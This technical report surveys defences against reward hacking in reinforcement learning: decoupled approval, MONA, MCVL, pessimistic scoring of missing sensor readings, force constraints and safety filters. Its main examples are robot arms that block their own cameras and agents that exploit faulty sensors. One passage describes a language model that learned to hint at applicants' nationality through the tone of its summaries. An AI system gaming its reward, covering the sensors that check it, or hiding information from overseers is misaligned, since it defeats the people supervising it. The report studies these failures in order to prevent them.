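Decoupled approval can tolerate some blocked views. If a covered lens leads the supervisor to give every query the same rating, the policy updates from those ratings average to zero. The agent learns nothing while the lens is covered, but its other updates still move the policy in the right direction.

The error from a blocked view no longer cancels when it affects the ratings of some queries more than others. Suppose a vision model rates proposed movements from the current camera image, and the arm is hovering in front of the lens as if it were holding an object. The model may rate "stay here" highly, because the grasp seems to have worked, and rate "move away" no higher than before.

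The two-action example shows how much this matters. Suppose tampering adds 10 only to ratings of the tampering action itself. If p is the probability of tampering, the average push towards it is

p(1 − p) × (10p − 1)

At p = 0.5 this is +1, so the agent learns to tamper even with decoupling. Below p = 0.1 it is negative and the agent learns to stop, because it rarely asks about tampering while tampering is inflating the answer. An arm that seldom blocks its camera at the start of training might therefore continue to leave it unblocked, while one that often blocks it by accident could learn to block it more.

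Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that equal corruption is too strong an assumption for many real settings. They expect a similar guarantee may hold when actions that inflate their own ratings are rare enough, but do not prove it.

On a physical robot, the supervisor also has to predict the results of movements that the robot never makes in order to rate them. A person can hardly do this for a set of motor currents. Uesato and colleagues suggest rating goal positions instead, but a single goal position can then be enough to put the arm in front of the lens.

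### Camera Dropbox

*A toy model of the control problem* (Armstrong, 2015) describes the best-known toy problem about a blocked camera. A robot pushes blocks around a grid, and its designers want it to push exactly one into a hole. A camera watches the row that leads to the hole, and a separate program switches the robot off as soon as the camera shows a block going in. The robot can push one block in front of the camera and then push the others into the hole unseen.

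In Armstrong's version, the robot receives its single reward with a probability of 99% if one block is in the hole and 99.99% if two are. A second block therefore adds only 0.0099 points to the expected reward, so blocking the camera increases the robot's expected total only if the penalty for each step is almost zero. Armstrong notes that a robot with no model of the camera could still learn to block it by trial and error. In *Toy model of the AI control problem animated version*, a planning robot found the most efficient way to block the camera once it looked 20 steps ahead.

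Farquhar and colleagues made the trick much more profitable. Their version, Camera Dropbox, has a 4-by-4 grid and two boxes. Each box in the hole pays 1 point and each step costs 0.01. The episode ends when the camera sees a box enter the hole, or after 50 steps. If the honest plan takes n₁ steps and the plan that blocks the camera takes n₂, the totals are

1 − 0.01n₁ and 2 − 0.01n₂

so blocking the camera pays whenever it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. With a limit of 50 steps, any blocking plan that the agent can finish in time is worth more than the honest one.

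### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the algorithm looks for the action that maximises

immediate reward + approval

and ignores all later rewards. The approval is a supervisor's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. In the causal diagram, this cuts every chain that runs from an action to a later reward. The agent still has to prepare for the future, but it earns credit only for preparations that the supervisor considers useful.

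Suppose, with invented step counts, that the honest plan takes 8 steps and the blocking plan takes 25. Under ordinary training, the plans earn totals of 0.92 and 1.75, so the agent learns to block the camera. Under MONA, the supervisor expects the agent to push in one box as intended, so the approval does not include reward for a second box. After an honest first step, 7 steps remain, so the approval is 0.93. After a first step towards blocking the camera, the honest plan would need 10 more steps, so the approval is 0.90. Subtracting the penalty for the first step gives 0.92 and 0.89, so the agent takes the honest step.

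Farquhar and colleagues then let the agent count rewards over several steps before relying on approval. With accurate approval, an agent that looked one step ahead behaved as intended, but blocking the camera became more common as this planning horizon grew, because a horizon long enough to include the second box restores the reason to do so. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all. Even with large errors, though, some horizons gave good performance without any blocked cameras. In a variant where blocking the camera took two or three boxes, longer horizons were safe.

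The method also worked with neural networks. Using the original project's published data, Heath (2026) calculated in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that ordinary training ended with the agent exploiting the camera in 91.5% of cases and behaving as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the rates were 0.0% and 99.9%. Farquhar and colleagues also started from a policy that always blocked the camera, and MONA trained it to stop. This test matters because an agent could also behave well only because it never discovered the trick.

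### Where the approval comes from

Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval in Camera Dropbox from a policy that already performed the task as intended. A designer with such a policy for a real robot would have less need to train another, although MONA can in principle improve on the policy used to calculate approval.

Heath replaced this ideal approval with a learned one. One network estimated the probability that an action belonged to intended behaviour, another estimated the probability that it belonged to an exploit, and the difference served as approval. The best run showed no blocked-camera exploits, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of cases. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. An agent that usually fails to push in even one box has few chances to push in two, so the absence of exploits is weak evidence that learned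 approval is safe.

Approval must also not depend on the action's outcome. Farquhar and colleagues showed this with a language model that summarised loan applications and then decided on them. In their artificial data set, the applicant's nationality predicted the correct decision, but the summaries were not supposed to reveal nationality. When the researchers based approval of each summary on a second, fixed model's decision, the first model learned to hint at nationality through the summary's tone. A robot's designer would make the same mistake by approving a movement because a simulated continuation scored highly on the camera's reading. If the score was high because the camera was blocked, the approval would reward the blocking.

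### Exploits that fit into one step

MONA removes the incentive to set up an exploit in advance, but not the incentive to use one that earns reward immediately. In Camera Dropbox, suppose one box is accidentally in front of the camera, another is already in the hole, and a third is next to the hole. Pushing the third box in earns a point in a single step, so short-sighted training would still reward it.

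What counts as a single step depends on how engineers define the robot's actions. If the policy sends ten small motor commands a second, the arm may need a dozen to reach the lens, and the supervisor can discourage each one by giving it low approval. If each action is a target position, the arm can cover the lens in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making steps small enough for the supervisor to judge each one accurately. But a supervisor who judges small movements from a single camera can still mistake hovering near an object for grasping it, and training with MONA would then reinforce hovering.

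Short-sighted training also reduces performance when a good strategy looks pointless to the supervisor. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised trying monitoring first on the systems of the time, and proposed MONA mainly for systems whose plans people can no longer follow.

### Checking each experience before learning from it

MONA needs a supervisor at every step. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (MCVL) instead tries to keep corrupted readings out of the training data. It applies the older idea of judging plans by the current reward function to learning. Before the agent learns from a new experience, the software predicts how that experience would change the agent's behaviour and checks whether the agent's current values favour the change.

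Training starts with clean data in which no exploit occurs. From these, the software fits a reward model R, which predicts the reward for an action, and a value function Q, which predicts the total of future rewards. It then repeats these steps:

1. The agent acts and receives a reward.
2. If the reward is close to R's prediction, the software adds the experience to its training data without further checks.
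3. Otherwise, it makes two copies of the agent. It trains one copy with the new experience and the other without it, for the same number of updates.
4. It runs both copies in a model of the world and scores their behaviour with R and Q, which it holds fixed during the comparison.
5. If the copy that learned from the new experience scores at least as well as the other, the software keeps the experience. If not, it discards the experience and restarts the episode.
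6. It trains the real agent, along with R and Q, on the data it has kept.

The score of one simulated run of n steps is

R₀ + γR₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Rₙ₋₁ + γⁿQₙ

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

In the example from the start of the report, a simulated running robot has a faulty motion sensor that adds at least 4,000 points after a hard impact at speed. Those points are far above R's prediction, so they trigger the check. The copy that learns from them starts to seek hard impacts. R was trained only on ordinary movement and gives no bonus for impacts, so that copy scores worse for running and the software discards the experience.

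The comparison works only if step 3 includes enough training. When the researchers compared policies after a single update, the check failed because the agent's behaviour had barely changed. By the time it did change, R and Q had already learned to assign the exploit a high value. Penalising suspicious experiences worked less well than discarding them, because the penalties discouraged the copies from developing the exploit, and the software could then no longer predict where an experience would lead.

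The paper proves a simple guarantee. If the score of each copy is within ε of its true value, their difference is wrong by at most 2ε, so the method rejects any experience that would lower true performance by more than 2ε. With the settings for most of the gridworlds (γ = 0.95 and n = 30), the worst-case error is

ε = 15.7 × (error in R per step) + 0.21 × (error in Q)

A small error in R matters much more than an equal error in Q because the error in R can recur at every step. In practice, some of these errors cancel because the software scores both copies the same way.

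### Simulated sensor faults

The researchers tested MCVL on four gridworlds and three simulated robots. The first robot, Ant, has four legs and the faulty motion sensor. The second, HalfCheetah, runs in a vertical plane and has a faulty optical-flow sensor that overestimates speed close to the ground. When its front tip drops below a set height at high speed, it earns one extra point per millimetre, or at least 230 points at a time. The third, Reacher, is the arm from the start of the report, which earns 50 points after holding down a simulated button for 15 steps in a row. In all three, the software adds points when the conditions are met, without simulating the physics of a sensor.

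For each task, the researchers ran MCVL ten times and the standard algorithm twenty times, ten on the faulty reward and ten on the true reward. The standard algorithm learned the exploits when trained on the faulty reward. In Ant, seeking hard impacts also made the robot's movement unstable. In all seven tasks, MCVL's true performance ended close to that of the standard algorithm trained on the true reward. Its average in HalfCheetah was slightly lower, but within the margin of error.

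The extra checks made training slower:

| Simulated robot | Standard training | MCVL | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 75 minutes | 135 minutes | 1.8 |
| Ant | 68 minutes | 206 minutes | 3.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 65 minutes | 272 minutes | 4.2 |

Most of the difference between robots comes from how often a surprising reward triggers a check. In the gridworlds, a typical check took 10,000 training updates and 1,200 simulated steps.

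A simpler method did almost as well on the robots. The researchers fitted the reward model R to the clean data, froze it and trained the policy on its predictions, ignoring the faulty rewards. This matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, including all three robots. It was somewhat less reliable than MCVL, since three HalfCheetah runs ended below the worst run trained on the true reward, compared with one for MCVL. In one Ant run, the policy exploited errors in the frozen model and its true performance collapsed. The robot tasks are therefore good evidence that a reward model fitted to clean data can resist these faults, though they only weakly support the need for MCVL's checks. The checks made a clear difference in one gridworld, where the frozen model had not captured the true reward.

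### Clean data and a model that isn't fooled

Without clean data at the start, MCVL did no better than the standard algorithm. The three robots could collect clean data by moving at random, because random movement rarely triggers the faults. In the gridworlds, random movement quickly triggers the exploits, so the researchers had to build a version of each task with the exploit removed. Random movement would not produce clean data for a physical arm that often blocks its camera by accident, either.

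MCVL had a second requirement in the tomato-watering task. It avoided the bucket only when the researchers gave it a world model that tracked the real tomatoes. If the model had predicted only what the agent would see, the copy of the agent that stood in the bucket would have scored well. This is the problem of false inputs again, and MCVL solves it only if someone supplies a model that stays accurate when the agent's observations are false.

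In its main tests, MCVL used the simulator's exact physics to score the copies. A learned model also worked in the one simple gridworld where the researchers tried it. The method was sensitive to changes in what the agent saw. In another gridworld, showing ten supervisors on screen instead of one made the check less consistent, even though the task was the same.

Slow drift could also get past the check. R keeps learning from the rewards that the software accepts, so its predictions can follow the drift, much as a Kalman filter's estimates can. The paper does not test this, but notes that the check can catch an exploit only if the exploit raises the reward by more than the threshold.

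### What each method has to trust

Each of these methods protects the robot's learning from some corrupted readings by relying on something else to be correct:

| Method | What has to be trustworthy | What can still pay |
|---|---|---|
| Judging plans by the current reward function | The inputs to that function | Making the inputs false |
| Decoupled approval | The ratings, apart from an error that is equal for all queries | Actions that inflate their own ratings |
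| MONA | The supervisor's judgement of each step, made without seeing the result | Exploits that fit into one step |
| MCVL | The starting data, the reward model and the model of the world | Faults in the starting data, and errors too small to trigger a check |

For a robot whose arm can block its camera, the best method depends on what its engineers can protect. If they have a person or a second sensor that can judge proposed movements, MONA needs the fewest assumptions about how the blocked view distorts the reward. If they have a good simulator and a supply of clean attempts, they could use MCVL, or start with the frozen reward model, which takes fewer resources. Decoupled approval suits faults that shift every score by the same amount, such as a constant offset in a force sensor that feeds the rating. Engineers can also combine the methods, since MONA's short-sighted training discourages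 the robot from setting up a corruption and decoupling removes some of the gain from one already within reach.

All the experiments in these papers took place in simulation. The simulator also supplied the part of each method that had to be trustworthy, which was either true rewards for training the supervisor, a policy that already solved the task, or exact physics. On a physical robot, that part has to come from people, sensors or models, all of which can make errors.

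## Rewards and limits that make a robot protect its sensors

Methods such as decoupled approval change how a robot learns from its reward. Designers can also change the reward itself, so that the robot earns less when it loses a sensor, or limit what the robot may do to its sensors. Either way, they must first decide how to score a missing reading.

### Scoring a missing reading

Suppose an arm loses 2 points for every step in which a force sensor registers contact. In an attempt of 100 steps, the arm moves freely for 10 steps, scrapes along a shelf for 40 and moves freely for the last 50. With a working sensor it loses 80 points. If the sensor's cable comes loose, the software can count each missing reading as zero points, hold the last value, or assume the worst. The arm makes the same movements in every row of this table:

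| Sensor fails | Pay zero | Hold last value | Assume the worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | −80 | −80 | −80 |
| After step 10, just before contact | 0 | 0 | −180 |
| After step 20, during contact | −20 | −180 | −180 |
| After step 60, after contact | −80 | −80 | −160 |

If the software applies no penalty when the sensor is dead, the arm saves 2 points for every step of contact, and it can avoid the whole penalty by pulling out the cable before it reaches the shelf. If the software keeps using the last reading, the arm also avoids the penalty when the sensor fails before contact, but it is penalized at every later step when the sensor fails during contact. A policy can therefore learn to disable the sensor before contact. If the software assumes the worst possible reading, losing the sensor never raises the total reward.

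If a missing step scores m and the true score would have been r, hiding that step gains m − r. To rule out any gain, m must be no higher than the lowest possible r. Setting m to the average score, −0.8 in the example, would still let the robot gain 1.2 points by hiding a step of contact. Zero is safe only if no step can score lower, as in a task that scores 1 for holding an object and 0 otherwise. Ending the attempt when the sensor fails has the same effect as scoring the remaining steps zero, so the software has to penalize those steps too.

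For a doubtful reading, the software can mix the two scores according to its confidence c that the sensor works:

score = c × r + (1 − c) × (lowest possible score)

If the sensor registers no contact and c is 0.7, the step scores −0.6. If the arm is actually touching the shelf, an accurate reading would score 1.4 points lower, so the mixture reduces the gain from a false reading but does not remove it.

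Assuming the worst about missing readings also penalizes the robot for faults it did not cause. If random faults remove 5% of readings, an arm that never touches anything loses about 10 points per attempt. A policy may then avoid places with poor reception even when the robot has work there.

### Learning when some rewards stay hidden

Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, tested a pessimistic rule in small simulated worlds. In one grid, the agent earns 1 point for reaching a treasure and 0.1 for a gold bar, and loses 10 for reaching a snake. It also loses 10 points in some other cells, but never observes that penalty. A button switches reward monitoring on, and the agent loses 0.2 points for each step it stays on.

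The algorithm assumes the lowest possible reward for any action whose reward it has never observed. Because this pessimism alone would stop the agent from trying actions whose reward it could learn, the algorithm sets aside some episodes in which the agent is rewarded for uncovering an unseen reward. These episodes become rarer as training goes on. The agent learned to avoid the hidden penalties and reach the treasure, even when monitoring revealed rewards only 5% of the time. An older algorithm never revised its random initial reward estimates for the cells with hidden penalties and kept visiting those cells.

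Once the agent has observed a reward, the algorithm uses the average of the observed values whether or not monitoring is on. In the shelf example, it would keep penalizing contact after the cable came loose, as long as the robot could still determine from its joint sensors that it was at the shelf. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, extended this idea to neural networks with a simulated plant-watering robot. A reward model trained on the visible rewards predicted the missing ones, which gave nearly optimal policies in some tasks. Counting missing rewards as zero, or leaving those steps out of training, could give worse policies. The reward model's predictions can also be wrong in unfamiliar places, so the paper proposes a cautious version that samples several reward models and trains on the average of the worst few.

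Both papers assume that the agent receives either the true reward or nothing. That assumption fits a loose cable well, but a camera still produces a picture when an arm blocks its lens, so the software would first have to detect that the picture is useless.

*Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes a task in which the agent loses points for monitoring and receives its reward whether or not it observes that reward. The agent has to switch monitoring on to learn the task, but the best policy afterwards is to leave it off. This is a problem for engineers who want the readings as a check. If using a sensor takes a robot time or energy, the designer has to reward its use or require it.

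### Keeping a target in view

Drones lose sight of a target easily because they tilt to accelerate, and a fixed camera tilts with them. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PerchRL*, trained a drone to land on a steeply tilted moving platform, and added two penalties for poor visibility:

direction penalty = η × (1 − cos φ)

estimate penalty = β × g × (error in the platform's estimated position)

Here φ is the angle between the camera's axis and the direction of the platform, and η and β set the size of the penalties. The direction penalty is zero when the camera points straight at the platform, 0.13η at 30 degrees and η at 90 degrees. The factor g starts at 1 and grows, up to a maximum, with the time since the camera lost sight of the platform, so the same error then brings a larger penalty.

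The simulator supplied the platform's true position, so a misleading picture could not reduce either penalty. Lu and colleagues then tested the trained policy on a physical drone. The drone landed on 7 of 10 attempts in each of two hard scenarios, with the platform tilted by 70 degrees and moving at up to 2.7 metres per second. Losing sight of the platform caused three of the six failures.

In simulation, the penalties were not enough without a running estimate of the platform's motion and a signal that fell from 1 towards 0 the longer the view was lost. With these inputs and no penalties, the drone did nearly as well as the full system.

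*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) gives an aircraft a bonus for keeping the target it is chasing in view. The bonus is highest when the target is in the centre of the image, falls to zero at the edge, and scales with the detector's confidence. A separate penalty for losing the target for a long time can outweigh the reward for getting closer. The policy flew in real tests. A confident false detection in the centre would earn the same bonus as a real one, so this design depends more on the detector than a penalty based on true positions does.

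Planners can use similar terms without learning. Model predictive control plans a short sequence of movements, carries out the first and plans again, many times a second. Perception-aware versions add a penalty for letting the target leave the image. *SCOPE* (2026), a paper on planning flights with a limited field of view, cites a 2018 version for quadrotors. Lu and colleagues object that such planners struggle with fast, irregular targets because they need accurate predictions of the target's motion and a lot of computing power.

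A robot can sometimes learn to keep its target in view without a specific reward for visibility. The racing drone in *Dream to Fly* (2025) flies from camera images, and it learned to face the next gate because it could not steer well otherwise. Needing a sensor for control gives a robot an incentive to protect it, but that incentive does not extend to a camera used only to compute the reward.

Visibility terms based on angles also miss obstructions. A gripper can block the camera's view even when the camera points exactly at the target, so the designer has to add a test for whether the robot's own body is in the line of sight.

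### Force limits and the price of breaking them

A limit on force suits sensors that a hard blow can damage. The designer asks for the highest average reward with an average cost C no greater than a limit d, where the cost counts violations. Training then maximises

reward − λ × (C − d)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the price of a violation. After each round of training, the software adjusts it:

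λ_new = max(0, λ_old + step size × (C − d))

For example, a designer might allow one violation per 100 contacts. If the robot commits five and the step size is 0.1, λ rises by 0.4. It keeps rising until the robot meets the limit, and falls if violations drop below the limit.

The threshold should be below the force at which the sensor saturates. If a sensor saturates at 100 newtons, a threshold of 80 catches every saturated reading, but no reading can exceed a threshold of 120, so no violation would be recorded. Missing readings should also count as violations, or the robot could meet the limit by disconnecting the sensor. Even then, the limit applies only to the average rate of violations, so a policy with one violation per 100 contacts satisfies it even if that one blow ruins the sensor.

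Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, applied a fixed penalty for hiding things from a sensor. A simulated cleaning robot could carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug, and a sensor counted the cells that did not look dirty. When trained on the sensor's count alone, the robot reached 23 out of a possible 24 but delivered no dirt. Osei then subtracted 2 points each time the robot covered dirt or ended an episode still carrying it. Covering a cell raised the count by 1, so the robot now lost a point overall by doing so. The retrained robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four pieces of dirt, with the same sensor count of 23.

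Besides the penalty, the second robot had 800 training episodes instead of 500, and half of every training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. The combination worked on one small map, but the experiment doesn't show how much the penalty contributed.

Osei also proved an exact relation for this world. Every piece of dirt that disappears from the sensor's count ends up covered, still in the robot's hold, or in the bin. The charges count the first two outcomes, so

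rise in sensor count = dirt delivered + number of charges

A robot that can incur at most K charges therefore delivers at least the rise in the sensor count minus K. This holds only if every covering is recorded perfectly, as it is in the simulation, where covering is a separate, named action. A physical arm has no such action, and an engineer who could reliably detect every way of hiding dirt could correct the sensor's count directly.

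### Filters that veto a movement

To enforce a cap like Osei's, software could remove the covering action once the robot has used it K times. This is a simple safety filter, a program that checks each proposed action and replaces those that break a rule. A common form for continuous movement defines a safety margin h and requires

h_next ≥ (1 − a) × h_now

with a between 0 and 1. Let h be the distance between a gripper and a camera, minus 10 cm. With h at 20 cm and a at 0.2, the next movement may not reduce h below 16 cm, and the one after that may not reduce it below 12.8. The gripper slows as it approaches and never comes within 10 cm of the camera.

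A policy learns from a penalty only after trying the forbidden movement, perhaps many times. A filter blocks the movement from the start, so the policy never knocks the camera while learning and never collects the high score that covering the lens might bring. But the filter relies on the joint readings and the stored camera position, so if the camera's mount has slipped 3 cm towards the arm, a 10 cm margin is really 7 cm.

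If training doesn't penalize the policy for movements that the filter vetoes, the policy may keep proposing them, and the arm may move straight toward the lens when someone switches the filter off. A small penalty for each veto discourages these proposals. The filter must not base its decisions on a sensor that the policy can interfere with.

### Paying for information and recalibration

A reward for information encourages a robot to point its sensors where they will reduce its uncertainty. Malczyk, Kulkarni and Alexis (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Active Perception in Autonomous Navigation*, added one to the navigation reward of a flying robot that can turn its own camera. The added term rewards information about the voxels (small cubes of space) around the robot. The robot flew more safely than versions with a fixed camera.

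One standard measure of information is the fall in entropy. If p is the probability that a voxel contains an obstacle, its entropy in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

An unknown voxel has an occupancy probability of p = 0.5 and an entropy of 1. If a clear reading raises p to 0.99, the entropy falls to 0.08 and the robot earns the difference, 0.92. It earns the same if the reading is wrong, because entropy measures the certainty of the estimate, not its accuracy. A drifting camera that keeps placing walls in new positions could therefore look informative.

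Rewards for recalibration have a similar weakness. If a robot earns a bonus every time it visits a reference object, it may keep visiting just to collect the bonus. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested a repeatable bonus of this kind in a gridworld where an agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. With a fixed reward for each pick-up or door movement, the agents in all 20 runs learned to repeat the rewarded events, picking up objects about 297 times per episode. Rewarding improved calibration instead would let a robot earn rewards by knocking its camera out of alignment and then correcting it.

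A better scheme charges for the time since the last check. Suppose the charge grows by c points per second, every second, and a check costs k points of lost work. If the robot checks every T seconds, its average cost per second is

k/T + cT/2

which is lowest at T = √(2k/c). With k = 20 and c = 0.001, the best interval is 200 seconds. The software should reset the charge when the robot completes the check, whatever the check finds. If only a good result counted, the robot would gain by spoiling the check.

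### When sensor health becomes the target

Designers might combine blur, residuals and time since calibration into one health score and reward the robot for keeping it high. This adds another measured reward, and if its weight is too large, the robot can earn more by standing still than by working. Suppose the robot gets w points for each step with healthy sensors. If it stands still for 100 steps, it earns 100w points. If it works for those 100 steps, it earns 10 points for the task but has healthy sensors on only 90 steps, for a total of 90w + 10. Standing still therefore earns more points whenever w is greater than 1.

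If a robot is rewarded only for changes in health, and penalized for every decline, it gains nothing by idling or by breaking a sensor and repairing it, because the rewards over an attempt add up to the final health minus the initial health. Metoyer tested a reward of this form in the main experiments and found a different problem.

The agent had three "needs": to see something new, to pick up an object and to open a door. Each was a number between 0 and 1 that started at 0.5, grew slowly and fell when the agent did what the need called for. Let D be the sum of their squares. The agent earned the fall in D at each step, in addition to its reward for the task. Over an episode of T steps the payments cancel except for the first and last terms:

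(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T ≤ 3 × 0.5² = 0.75

So the agent could never earn more than 0.75 from this signal. Metoyer then let some agents set all three needs to zero with a single action. In one group of settings, with 20 runs each, the results were:

| Training signal | Runs that learned the task |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 11 |
| Task reward and needs, no reset | 20 |
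| Free reset | 1 |
| Reset costs 0.01 | 3 |
| Reset costs 0.1 | 20 |
| Reset costs 1 | 20 |

Across all four settings of this task, 2 of 80 runs succeeded with the free reset and 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, the free reset cut successes from 20 of 20 to none.

The agents abandoned the task even though they could have earned more reward by completing it. An episode without success could earn at most 0.75. On each of 200 maps that Metoyer checked afterwards, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by pressing reset once or twice and also reaching the goal, so someone who analysed only the incentives would have judged the signal safe. The agents never learned to do this. Their behaviour stayed close to random, which still collected 93 to 96% of the 0.75. Metoyer suggests that the frequent small rewards for resetting kept the agents from learning from the rare reward for reaching the goal,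 but did not test this explanation.

A sensor-health score resembles this signal if the robot can restore the score easily. Zeroing a force sensor is the closest match, because it takes only a moment and clears the residual even when the gripper is pressing on a table. Cleaning a lens or visiting a reference object takes time away from the task, which acts as a penalty. The needs in the experiment also had no effect on the agent's abilities, whereas a robot with a clean camera usually works better. Metoyer used one learning algorithm in two gridworlds, so the threshold between 0.01 and 0.1 can't be used to set the penalty for a robot. The experiments do give designers a reason to penalize every reset and to check that the robot still learns its task.

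Testing many health scores and keeping the best would not be enough if the tests left out the reset. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, used 1,560 training runs to search for a reward that helped agents learn. With the winning reward, agents succeeded in 20 of 20 runs on one task. When Metoyer retrained agents on the same reward with a free reset available, only 4 of 20 succeeded.

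### Training with simulated sensor loss

Even a careful robot's sensors fail, so engineers often remove or distort readings during training. In PerchRL's simulator, the drone received no measurement whenever the platform left the camera's view. The simulator also varied the camera's angle by up to 5 degrees and the measurement rate between 20 and 60 per second. On the physical drone, the policy kept flying towards the platform while its estimate was good and turned to recovering the view only when the estimate became unreliable.

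This behaviour is useful, but it also means that the policy will give up its view when that helps it land. Suppose the same camera guides a robot and provides the images used to score it. Blocking the lens raises the average reward by 0.2 through scoring errors but lowers it by 0.5 because the robot works badly when blind, so training discourages blocking. If practice with missing images reduces that loss to 0.1, blocking the lens raises the average reward by a net 0.1, and training encourages it.

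PerchRL's experiments don't measure this second effect. The full system had the steadiest view of the platform and the highest success rate, so a policy can tolerate visual loss and still keep the platform in view. But the full system also included the visibility penalties, and the comparison had no vision-based version trained without simulated visual loss. To isolate the effect, engineers could train one policy with missing images and one without, give both the same reward from a camera they can block, and count how often each policy blocks it.

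The ways that images are lost in simulation probably matter too. If images disappear at random, the policy learns that its actions don't affect the loss. It can learn which movements make it lose the view if images disappear because the drone has turned away, as in PerchRL. A designer can combine this with a pessimistic score for missing readings, so that the robot can work without a sensor but isn't rewarded for losing it.

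### Why a blanket ban on blocking goes too far

A robot can't take a part out of a deep bin without putting its arm between the part and an overhead camera. A rule against ever blocking the camera's view would forbid the job, and a heavy penalty for blocking it would push the robot to move awkwardly and drop more parts.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) defines an assistant's action as interfering with observation if another available action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but given the person more information. By this definition, a robot that blocks the camera's view while reaching into the bin is not interfering if every way of reaching in blocks it, but it is interfering if it then parks its arm in front of the lens when it could have parked to one side for the same reward.

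They also prove that an assistant with exactly the same goals as the person sometimes has to interfere. In their example, a person chooses a version of a program to install from a list. The assistant knows which versions will work but can only remove entries from the list. If two of five versions work, a person choosing blindly succeeds 40% of the time, but always succeeds if the assistant hides the three that don't.

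The assistant has no need to interfere if it can send the person messages freely, or if it knows nothing that the person doesn't. A robot that detects glare in one camera can report the glare instead of hiding the picture. Emmons and colleagues caution that messages take time to read and that people can misunderstand them.

An assistant may also have reason to interfere when people make mistakes. Suppose one of two settings is worth nothing and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual gives the exact values. A short summary says only which setting is better, so a person who reads only the summary expects that setting to be worth 4 on average. The person chooses the better setting with probability e^v / (e^v + 1), where v is its apparent value, and so makes more mistakes when the settings look similar. The person earns an average of 0.982 × 4 = 3.93 with the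 summary and (0.731 × 1 + 0.999 × 7)/2 = 3.86 with the manual, so withholding the manual helps slightly.

In a third case, the assistant shows the person a false choice to learn their preference. It doesn't need to do this if they can state the preference.

These results justify interference only when the assistant shares the person's goals. A robot trained on measured reward may block a camera because the reward model scores the blocked view as success, and the resulting image can look the same as one from a helpful robot. The theorems are therefore a reason not to ban all interference, but they don't support letting a trained policy decide when to hide something. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could tell users when they interfere and let users override the interference.

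For a robot arm that picks parts from a bin, a designer can forbid some kinds of sensor interference and allow others briefly. No ordinary task requires the arm to unplug a camera or overwrite its calibration, so a filter can block both actions. The arm often has to block a camera's view for a moment, and the designer can allow this while the arm is in the bin. The software would give no reward for apparent success during that time and would score the grasp only after the arm had moved aside and the camera had a clear view of the part. If the arm did not move aside within, say, five seconds, the attempt would count as a failure.
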